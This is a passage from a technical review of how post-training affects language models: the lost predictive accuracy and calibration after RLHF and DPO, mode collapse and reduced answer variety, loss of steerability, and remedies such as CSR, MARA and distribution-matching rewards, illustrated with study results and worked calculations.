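The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the instructions and conversations. This counts against the population claim, since assistant conversations are the most obvious population for a chat model to describe. The right population could be narrower, containing only answers that labellers would rate highly, but testing that claim would require a sample of such answers that doesn't come from the model itself.

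Li and colleagues then tried to recover the lost ability by training every base and RLHF model further on text from the same corpora, but the RLHF models still predicted worse than the base models. This doesn't prove that the ability is no longer in the weights, and they claim only that recovering it isn't trivial. They also lacked the resources to repeat the training with several random seeds.

RLHF could raise perplexity just by exaggerating a model's probabilities, without changing the order of the tokens. To check this, the researchers used a ranking test called the Shannon Game. The model reads a story passage with its last word missing, and the score is the number of wrong tokens it ranks above the right one.

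| Model | Exact word predicted | Wrong tokens ranked above the right one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Both chat models ranked the right word lower on average than their base models did, so exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. Only the smaller chat model's top guess became much less accurate. The 70B chat model predicted the exact word about one percentage point less often than its base model, only slightly more than the difference between the two base models.

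Li and colleagues suspect that a model of fixed capacity can't avoid this loss. Most openings can continue in many ways, and a good predictor should preserve that uncertainty. But a model that writes a long answer towards a goal benefits from being able to predict what it will write later, and it can do this by reusing the same passages in every answer. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human text, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. These measurements fit the argument but don't show that the loss is necessary. Li and colleagues suggest combining a base model that predicts with a fine-tuned model that acts.

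### Newer models

The models in that comparison are now several generations old, but a later study, *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), found the same loss. It scored open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. Better prediction gives better compression, so the score falls when perplexity rises. Post-training, meaning all fine-tuning after pretraining, lowered the score on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. The score fell more in recent models such as Qwen3, whose developers used several stages of reinforcement learning.

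The clearest case is Seed-OSS-36B, whose developers released three versions. The base model scored 0.17633 without synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and 0.17628 with it. The post-trained version scored 0.15995. If that version has the same tokenizer and size as the base model, its perplexity is about 9.2, compared with 6.1 for the base model. Adding instruction data to pretraining barely affected prediction, but post-training made it much worse. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to advanced reinforcement learning, although this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning.

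Another way to test the population claim is to specify a population and ask a model to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The error is the share of probability that would have to move for the model's samples to match the target distribution. In one of two runs, it averaged 0.16 to 0.22 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. One of the three, Mistral-7B-v0.3, had only supervised fine-tuning, according to its developers, so preference training can't be the sole cause. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training. Base models aren't reliable samplers either, and all three failed on both targets with five options.

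*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a contrary result from a benchmark of how accurately models describe real-world distributions. In every model family, the instruction-tuned model scored at least as well as its base model overall, though a few did worse on individual tasks. The base model scored zero on several tasks. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning makes a model better at answering questions about a population but worse at producing samples that resemble it.

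### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure calibration error, researchers group questions by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers 40 questions with 60% confidence and gets 22 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11.

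A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts 50% on yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes. That model is perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

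Log loss discourages miscalibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one of two answers whenever it meets a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, so training on log loss should find this improvement if it is easy to make.

A reward of 1 for a right answer has the opposite effect. In the biased-coin example, the best policy always answers "heads". A KL penalty keeps the policy from becoming certain, but the optimal policy is still overconfident.

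Yuan and colleagues' results support the argument about log loss. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. The researchers tried temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 on 14 base models, and all 14 predicted the mixed text best at 1. Adjusting the temperature after pretraining would therefore not have improved their predictions much.

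OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early observation of how post-training affects calibration. It plots accuracy against confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of a single token (A, B, C or D) gives the model's confidence in its whole answer. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites this report and a 2022 study as evidence that base models are typically calibrated in this sense and that RLHF often harms their calibration.

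### Grouping answers by meaning

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model answers in free-form text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens but express the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. For most mathematics answers, a program extracted the final result. For the other questions, a language model shortened each answer and identified which ones were equivalent. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

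The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Pretraining only ever scores the next token, so Nakkiran and colleagues had to explain why confidence in a meaning should come out right. Their explanation has three steps:

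1. A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its average log loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescales. To turn 70% into 60%, for example, the factor is about 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this step.
2. Pretraining should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn. They assume this, with partial support from earlier theory.
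3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide by meaning. To make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, whichever way it would phrase the answer. They prove a related but weaker result.

The third step gives a prediction that researchers can check without knowing the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to school mathematics problems. Models that could easily learn to predict their own answer distributions also tended to have low calibration error.

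The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. It doesn't imply calibration on questions about popular misconceptions, where a model that accurately reflects what people write will often be confidently wrong.

### What breaks calibration

Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Their developers had used different data and methods, so the most informative comparison is between stages of a single model's training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and then after DPO. The model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO and better calibrated at the two earlier stages.

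This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses log loss on text, while DPO fits labellers' choices. A DPO model can predict those choices accurately and still be overconfident about facts. The comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss because the DPO stage also introduced new data.

Base models can lose calibration without any fine-tuning. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On the school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. If 55% of a model's samples agree on an answer and such answers are right 95% of the time, its confidence is 40 percentage points too low. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this problem because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned. Fine-tuned models that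 reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

Miscalibration in a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence about preference training, unless researchers compare it with a base model that reasons the same way.

### Llama 2 and the wording of questions

Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers to each question and used the spread of those answers to measure uncertainty. They then used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. They call this calibration, but AUROC doesn't measure whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

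| Sampling | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, 2 answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Rewording the questions hardly helped the base model but closed about half of the gap for the chat model, whose answers depended more on the wording. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model overfit to particular phrasings, so 12 answers to one phrasing understate its uncertainty about the question. A simpler cause may also contribute. If a chat model gives the same answer 12 times to many questions, its samples can't show which of those answers are less reliable.

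### Information that the answers don't use

A model can also answer poorly when its internal states still contain the relevant information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average. The gap between the models' evidence on AI texts and on human texts, measured in standard deviations, shrank by 0.34.

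Post-training improved accuracy on another task, judging whether statements with and without negation were true. Several base models answered poorly, although the classifiers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states whether a statement was true. Post-training corrected those answers.

Laubrock also tested whether the models' probabilities respond correctly to background information. For example, if a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 50% to 80%, the odds that any given text is AI-written should quadruple under Bayes' rule. Base models changed their odds by less than Bayes' rule requires, and most post-trained models changed them by more.

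### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence from token probabilities, from agreement across samples, or from what the model writes when asked how sure it is. These measures can give different results for the same question. Suppose a model always answers Paris, but its first word is "Paris" only half the time and "It's" or "The" otherwise. If it also writes that it is 80% sure, its confidence is 50% measured by the probability of "Paris" as the first token, 100% by agreement across samples, and 80% by its own statement.

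A fall in one kind of confidence therefore doesn't show that the others fell. The GPT-4 plot used token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement. Neither result shows whether a chat model's written estimates are accurate.

Stated confidence can be unstable even in a model trained to report it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, examined a Llama model trained with RLCR, a method that rewards stated confidence for agreeing with correctness. The model assigned substantial probability to several different confidence scores for a single fixed answer. Its scores also varied across samples that gave the same answer in different words, and they did not track how often the samples agreed.

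### Training for calibration

If reward training damages calibration because the reward ignores confidence, developers can change the reward. RLCR and the similar method Rewarding Doubt train a model to write a confidence score with each answer, and reward it when the scores match its accuracy. Yu and colleagues' method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), instead trains the model to give answers that agree across samples.

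For each question, CSR samples eight answers. A right answer gets a reward of 1 plus λ times the share of the other samples that agree with it. A wrong answer gets only λ times the share that disagree with it. If λ = 1 and four of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43. Each wrong answer gets 4/7 ≈ 0.57 if the wrong answers are all the same, and 1 if they all differ. Training on this reward therefore makes wrong answers spread out and right ones cluster, so agreement becomes a better sign of correctness.

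Yu and colleagues prove that the agreement term alone gives no direct incentive to be right, so accuracy can stagnate. A large weight on this term could even be harmful. At λ = 2 in the same example, a wrong answer unlike all the others would score 2, while a right one would score 1.86. Yu and colleagues start with a low weight and raise it as correct answers become more common.

They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and three other collections. The table gives the average calibration error.

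| Training | Confidence measured by | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Agreement | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Reward for correctness only | Agreement | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated score | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| RLCR | Stated score | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| CSR | Agreement | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

CSR had the lowest average error for every model and also raised the average AUROC, for example from 0.75 to 0.83 for Llama. The comparison with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt is less direct because their results use a different kind of confidence. Training on correctness alone barely changed the average error, so in these runs CSR mostly improved the starting models' poor calibration rather than preventing training from making it worse.

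The improvement came with modestly lower accuracy than training with the correctness reward alone. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 27.0% with CSR and to 30.8% with the correctness reward alone. Rewarding Doubt shows why calibration error should be reported with accuracy. Its calibration error on Mistral nearly matched CSR's, but the model answered only 19% of the questions in one collection correctly, compared with 43% for CSR.

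CSR's reward lacks the guarantee that log loss has. With only two possible answers, the agreement term averages out to the probability of the right one, so it pushes an unsure model towards certainty, just as a correctness reward does. CSR can improve calibration on open-ended questions because probability can be spread over many wrong answers.

These methods show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to leave a model badly calibrated. But they calibrate it against the correctness of its answers, not against a population of text. A model could be perfectly calibrated on its answers and still be poor at predicting the next sentence of a news article.

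## Why do fine-tuned models give less varied answers?

A model can be well calibrated and still give nearly the same answer every time. Fine-tuned models often do this, and researchers call the concentration of output on a few answers mode collapse. There are three possible causes. The training objective may have a narrow target distribution, so that even perfect training produces a narrow model. Training may miss a broad target and produce a model narrower than the target. Or the example answers and preference labels may lack variety. The cause matters because a better optimiser helps when training misses a broad target, but when the target is narrow, it brings the model closer to that narrow target.

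### How a 70% majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose the base model, which is also the reference model here, assigns two answers equal probability, and 70% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer's reward is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the second's. Tilting multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by exp(0.85/β), which is the raters' 7-to-3 odds raised to the power 1/β.

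| β | Odds of the first answer | Share of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

If the base model is accurate, people write the two answers equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the second answer about once in 4,785 attempts, which matches neither how often people write it nor how often they prefer it. At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only because the base model gives both answers equally often, as in the moon-landing example. If the base model had favoured the first answer by 80 to 20, the trained model would favour it by about 90 to 10.

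The reward in this example is exact and training reaches the optimum, so the collapse isn't a malfunction. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 4,785 still satisfies it.

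### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the objective itself has a narrow optimum, which better data or more computing power wouldn't widen. The argument rests on the ratio rule for the tilted distribution, in which the log odds between two answers shift by the reward difference divided by β. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

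When a program checks answers, the correct ones usually get equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio as in the reference model, as in Dymetman's five-answer example. Suppose a base model gives a standard solution 45% of the time, an unusual but correct one 3% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Conditioning the base model on correctness raises the two solutions to 94% and 6%. Lowering β removes more of the wrong answers but leaves the standard solution 15 times as likely as the unusual one.

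When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The two end up equally likely only at β ≈ 0.13. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward one. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

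The case of equal rewards gives the weakest support for the paper's title. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and a split of 94 to 6 fails that test. But the imbalance was already in the base model, and training that preserves it does what Bayesian conditioning requires. The cases with unequal rewards are more serious, because the objective then creates an imbalance that neither the base model nor the raters had.

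The shape of the target affects the variety of a flexible model's answers more than the direction of the KL divergence, which Hubinger and colleagues blamed for lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted distributions to a target with two peaks. The direction changed the result for a single bell curve, but a flexible distribution learned both peaks with either direction.

### When training misses the target

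GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. The model received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They used an ordinary KL penalty with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up always giving the same answer. In most of these runs, that answer was 1, which the base model favoured.

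A narrow target can't fully explain this result. Since the two numbers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model. So the runs that settled on 2 ended at the answer that would be less likely at the optimum.

One explanation is that when gradient ascent raises the average reward, it changes an answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. If the model with the standard and unusual solutions has a separate logit for each answer and the KL penalty is negligible, the standard solution goes from 15 times as likely as the unusual one to about 146 times as likely by the time 99% of the answers are correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average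 reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and developers have to tune it carefully.

Dymetman describes a further problem that arises when the network can't represent the target. Concentrating on one valid answer is easy, because the network only has to learn one sequence of tokens. To match the base model conditioned on validity, it has to learn the right probabilities at every point where valid answers diverge. If only imperfect policies are available, a small β favours a narrow policy that gives valid answers more often, as in his earlier comparison of two such policies.

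He demonstrates this with the 27 three-token sequences from his earlier example, nine of which are valid because the first and last tokens match. This time he restricts the policy so that the third token can depend on the second but not on the first. Such a policy can be valid every time only if each second token always follows the same first token, which limits it to three sequences, one for each middle token. The table shows the results of gradient ascent, with variety again measured by the exponential of the entropy.

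| β | Most common sequences | Equivalent number of equally likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 1.0 |

The conditioned base model has a variety of about 7 on this measure. The restriction explains why the policy drops to three sequences, but not why it then drops to one. A policy that kept all three in the base model's proportions would be just as valid as the single-sequence policy and closer to the base model, so it would score higher at any β. The final collapse must therefore happen because gradient ascent fails to find the best available policy.

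Dymetman presents his argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He cites proofs that no network of the usual kind can match the targets defined by some simple checks. But the toy policy is far more limited than a real language model, which can use the whole preceding text, so the example doesn't show how much variety large models lose in this way.

### Narrow training data

An early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), found that models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers to the same input than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The models were built on LLaMA 7B and summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical content. On some measures, the RLHF models' answers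 to different inputs were also more alike. But these models generalised better to new kinds of input, so Kirk and colleagues saw a trade-off between generalisation and variety.

That comparison took the supervised model as its baseline, so it didn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss from the base model onwards. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. It has three lines:

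- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's supervised model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They used another network to turn each final answer's meaning into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the lists for the same prompt were. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

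| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both lines that had supervised fine-tuning, this stage caused the largest loss of variety. Preference training hadn't started yet, so it can't have caused that loss. Maximum likelihood explains it well, because if two similar teachers give answers with little variety, a model that reproduces those answers accurately will too. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct, which had more left.

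Instruct's supervised stage also recovered some of the variety Think had lost, typically about 40%, which suggests that broader data helps. But the new examples also left out the reasoning traces and added other kinds of task, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. Both lines ended with about the same variety, so in this family the data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

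RL-Zero kept most of its variety without a KL penalty, but it also improved much less than Think. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. These results don't show whether reinforcement learning strong enough to match Think would preserve variety.

A model's answers can become less varied in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The loss did not come from reasoning before answering. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Think's reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but its final answers became no more varied.

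### One-sided labels and the loss of steerability

Labels can also be narrow if they always favour the same view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The questions covered six such cultural contrasts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

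They distinguish default collapse from loss of steerability. In default collapse, a model almost always takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify a view. Under supervised fine-tuning, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data on nearly all the test questions, including those on topics left out of training. Steerability is a model's ability to answer from a given perspective when prompted to. The models started out highly steerable towards both sides, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to choose the other. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty for leaving the base model led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of steps.

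The tilted distribution predicts default collapse when labels are one-sided, but not the loss of steerability. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and adding an instruction to take a side makes a different prompt. The effect of training on neutral questions must have spread to instructed ones through the weights the model uses for both.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which answer expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. This ability declined along with steerability, so the models were mostly failing to identify the requested answer rather than refusing to give it. The loss was easy to reverse. The researchers took fully trained Llama models with almost no steerability left and briefly trained them to match answers with views. Both abilities rose above 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording,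 which may account for some of the recovery.

These experiments isolate one influence, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that the results describe commercial models, which are trained on many goals at once. Steerability also declined later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some models could still argue for a view in their own words after they had stopped selecting it from a list.

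### When narrowing is wanted

Some loss of variety is intended, because training is meant to stop a model from giving wrong answers, such as incorrect totals for a sum. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among the correct answers, using tasks where a program can check correctness.

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
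| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Conditioning the base model on correctness would keep the correct answers in the same proportions, so it can't explain much of the loss of variety in the first two rows. The low figures for code are less reassuring than they look, because Think's correct programs had become more alike when measured by program structure.

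When a model's correct answers become less varied, users gain less from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%. Think had little room to improve at 93%, but its answers were also nearly identical, so each one added little information. This kind of voting can also lower accuracy when a model's usual answer is wrong, and all the models scored lower with it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

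The trade-off is different for stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 7 completely different stories, while those from the final Think and Instruct models were as varied as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Fine-tuning helps a reader who wants one story, but hurts someone who wants several ideas or a publisher who receives submissions from many users of the same model.

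On contested questions, a narrow default may be useful when a model knows nothing about the user. Dierking and colleagues argue that users should be able to override it, which makes steerability more important than variety across repeated neutral prompts. But developers may want refusals of dangerous requests to be hard to override.

### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which makes the target uniform over good answers. A developer sets a threshold for a good reward and chooses as the anchor, z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Every good answer y then receives the reward

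r(z) + β · log( a(z)/a(y) )

The bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower starting probability, so all good answers have the same probability in the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1, for example, the unusual solution gets a bonus of 0.1 · ln 15 ≈ 0.27. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which instead divides each reward by the answer's current probability. Without a KL penalty, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The table compares the optima for the model with the two solutions, treating all its wrong answers as one. The following subsections describe the methods in the last two rows.

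| Objective | Standard solution | Unusual solution | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 45% | 3% | 52% |
| Ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 94% | 6% | Almost 0 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | Almost 0 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Entropy weight 0.1, closeness weight 0.05 | 79% | 21% | Almost 0 |
| Direct fit to the conditioned base model | 94% | 6% | 0 |

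In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both about equally often, with no loss of correctness. The evidence on open-ended requests is more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and checked the results with a second. With the usual KL penalty, MARA scored 1.45 on the second model and GRPO scored 1.32. MARA averaged 4.1 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO 4.0, a difference well within the margin of error, and MARA's answers varied slightly less in meaning. With the penalty reversed, MARA scored 1.60 and averaged 4.6 kinds of answer. In drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they weren't clearly more varied in overall structure.

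A uniform target also discards information from the base model. Suppose that for every natural way of writing a correct solution, there are a thousand awkward ways that also pass the checker. A uniform distribution over these solutions would produce a natural one only about 0.1% of the time. If the reward model overrates some rare answers, MARA makes those more likely too. In practice, training starts from a fluent model and adjusts only the answers that the model samples, so it may never get close to the uniform target.

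### Changing the penalty or the divergence

A KL penalty does two jobs, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* separates with the identity

−KL(q‖a) = entropy of q + Σ q(y) · log a(y)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the sum rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Karouzos and colleagues list separate weights for the two, a proposal by Slocum and colleagues, among the possible remedies. If η is the weight on entropy and γ the weight on closeness, the optimum is proportional to

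a(y)^(γ/η) · exp( r(y)/η )

In the 70–30 example, η = 1 keeps the split at 70 to 30 for any γ, because the two answers are equally likely under the reference model. Developers can let the model move further from the reference without exaggerating the majority's preference, which isn't possible with a single β. But when γ is smaller than η, the reference probabilities become flatter, much as they do at a high sampling temperature. In long answers, the model can then produce incoherent text unless the reward penalises it.

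Developers can use a different divergence in two ways. The first is to reverse the KL penalty, which changes the target but still keeps the reference model's ratio between answers with equal rewards. The second is to make the conditioned base model, p, the explicit target and train the policy, q, to minimise KL(p‖q). This amounts to maximum likelihood on valid samples from the base model. Dymetman favours this approach because it penalises a policy for leaving out valid answers. The usual direction, KL(q‖p), can't be used with this target because it is infinite for any policy with a nonzero probability of giving an invalid answer.

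Such a method helps when ordinary training misses the target, but it doesn't make the target more varied. It can also greatly reduce accuracy when the network can't represent the target. In Dymetman's restricted example, the policy that minimises KL(p‖q) gives valid outputs only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. He cites experiments from his work with Kruszewski and colleagues, in which methods closer to this direction of the KL divergence gave more variety but somewhat less precision.

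### Changing the data or setting the shares directly

Developers can choose preference pairs in which the winner is both good and unusual. In the 70–30 example, they could add pairs favouring the second answer until each answer won half the time. The reward difference would then disappear and DPO would keep the base model's even split, but the labels would no longer estimate what raters prefer. For supervised fine-tuning, Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting answers from several different models, although their results suggest that this may delay the loss of variety rather than prevent it.

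A more direct approach is to specify how often each kind of answer should appear. *MaD-RL* (2026) gives each answer a reward that depends on how far the sampled shares are from the developer's target, alongside the ordinary task reward. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for the KL divergence between the model's mix of perspectives and a chosen mix. Call the penalty's weight ω. The best share for each perspective is then proportional to

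(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) · (chosen share)^α, where α = ω / (β + ω)

If the chosen mix in the 70–30 example is 70 to 30, with β = 0.1 and ω = 1, the first answer's share is 82% instead of 99.98%. It rises only to 84% as β approaches zero, so stronger optimisation no longer eliminates the minority view. Within each perspective, the answers have the same proportions as under ordinary RLHF.

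Dierking and colleagues tried a version of this called stance-distribution matching on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An AI judge rated the stance of each sampled answer. In two preliminary tests, training made the rewarded view dominant on one cultural contrast and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. To save computation, the method pools the ratings across prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the opposite side on the others. They think pooling suits most uses because few people ask the same question repeatedly. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

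## Does preference training reweight existing behaviour or create new behaviour?

A fine-tuned model with less varied answers may still give only answers that the base model sometimes gave. We should expect this if preference training is an update on evidence, because an exact tilt only reweights the reference model's answers. It can make an answer far more or less likely, but it can't produce one that has zero probability under the reference model.

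Taken literally, this limit excludes almost nothing, because a base model gives some probability to nearly every string, an assumption Dymetman makes in his proofs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The useful question is therefore how improbable a behaviour was before training.

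The distinction between reweighting and creating makes sense for kinds of behaviour, such as flattering the user or reaching the right total, but not for single strings. If a tiny probability made a string new, almost everything a model writes would be new. Even a 500-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2, which is very predictable text, has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Suppose a behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than everything else the model might do. An exact tilt then changes its frequency as follows:

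| Frequency in the reference model | After a tilt at β = 0.1 | After a tilt at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% |

A tilt can turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into the usual one, and users who had never seen it would reasonably call it new. In practice, reinforcement learning is more limited, because it can reward only the answers it samples. With eight samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million behaviour turns up about once in 125,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, since developers supply the text.

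### Token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used tuned models to answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

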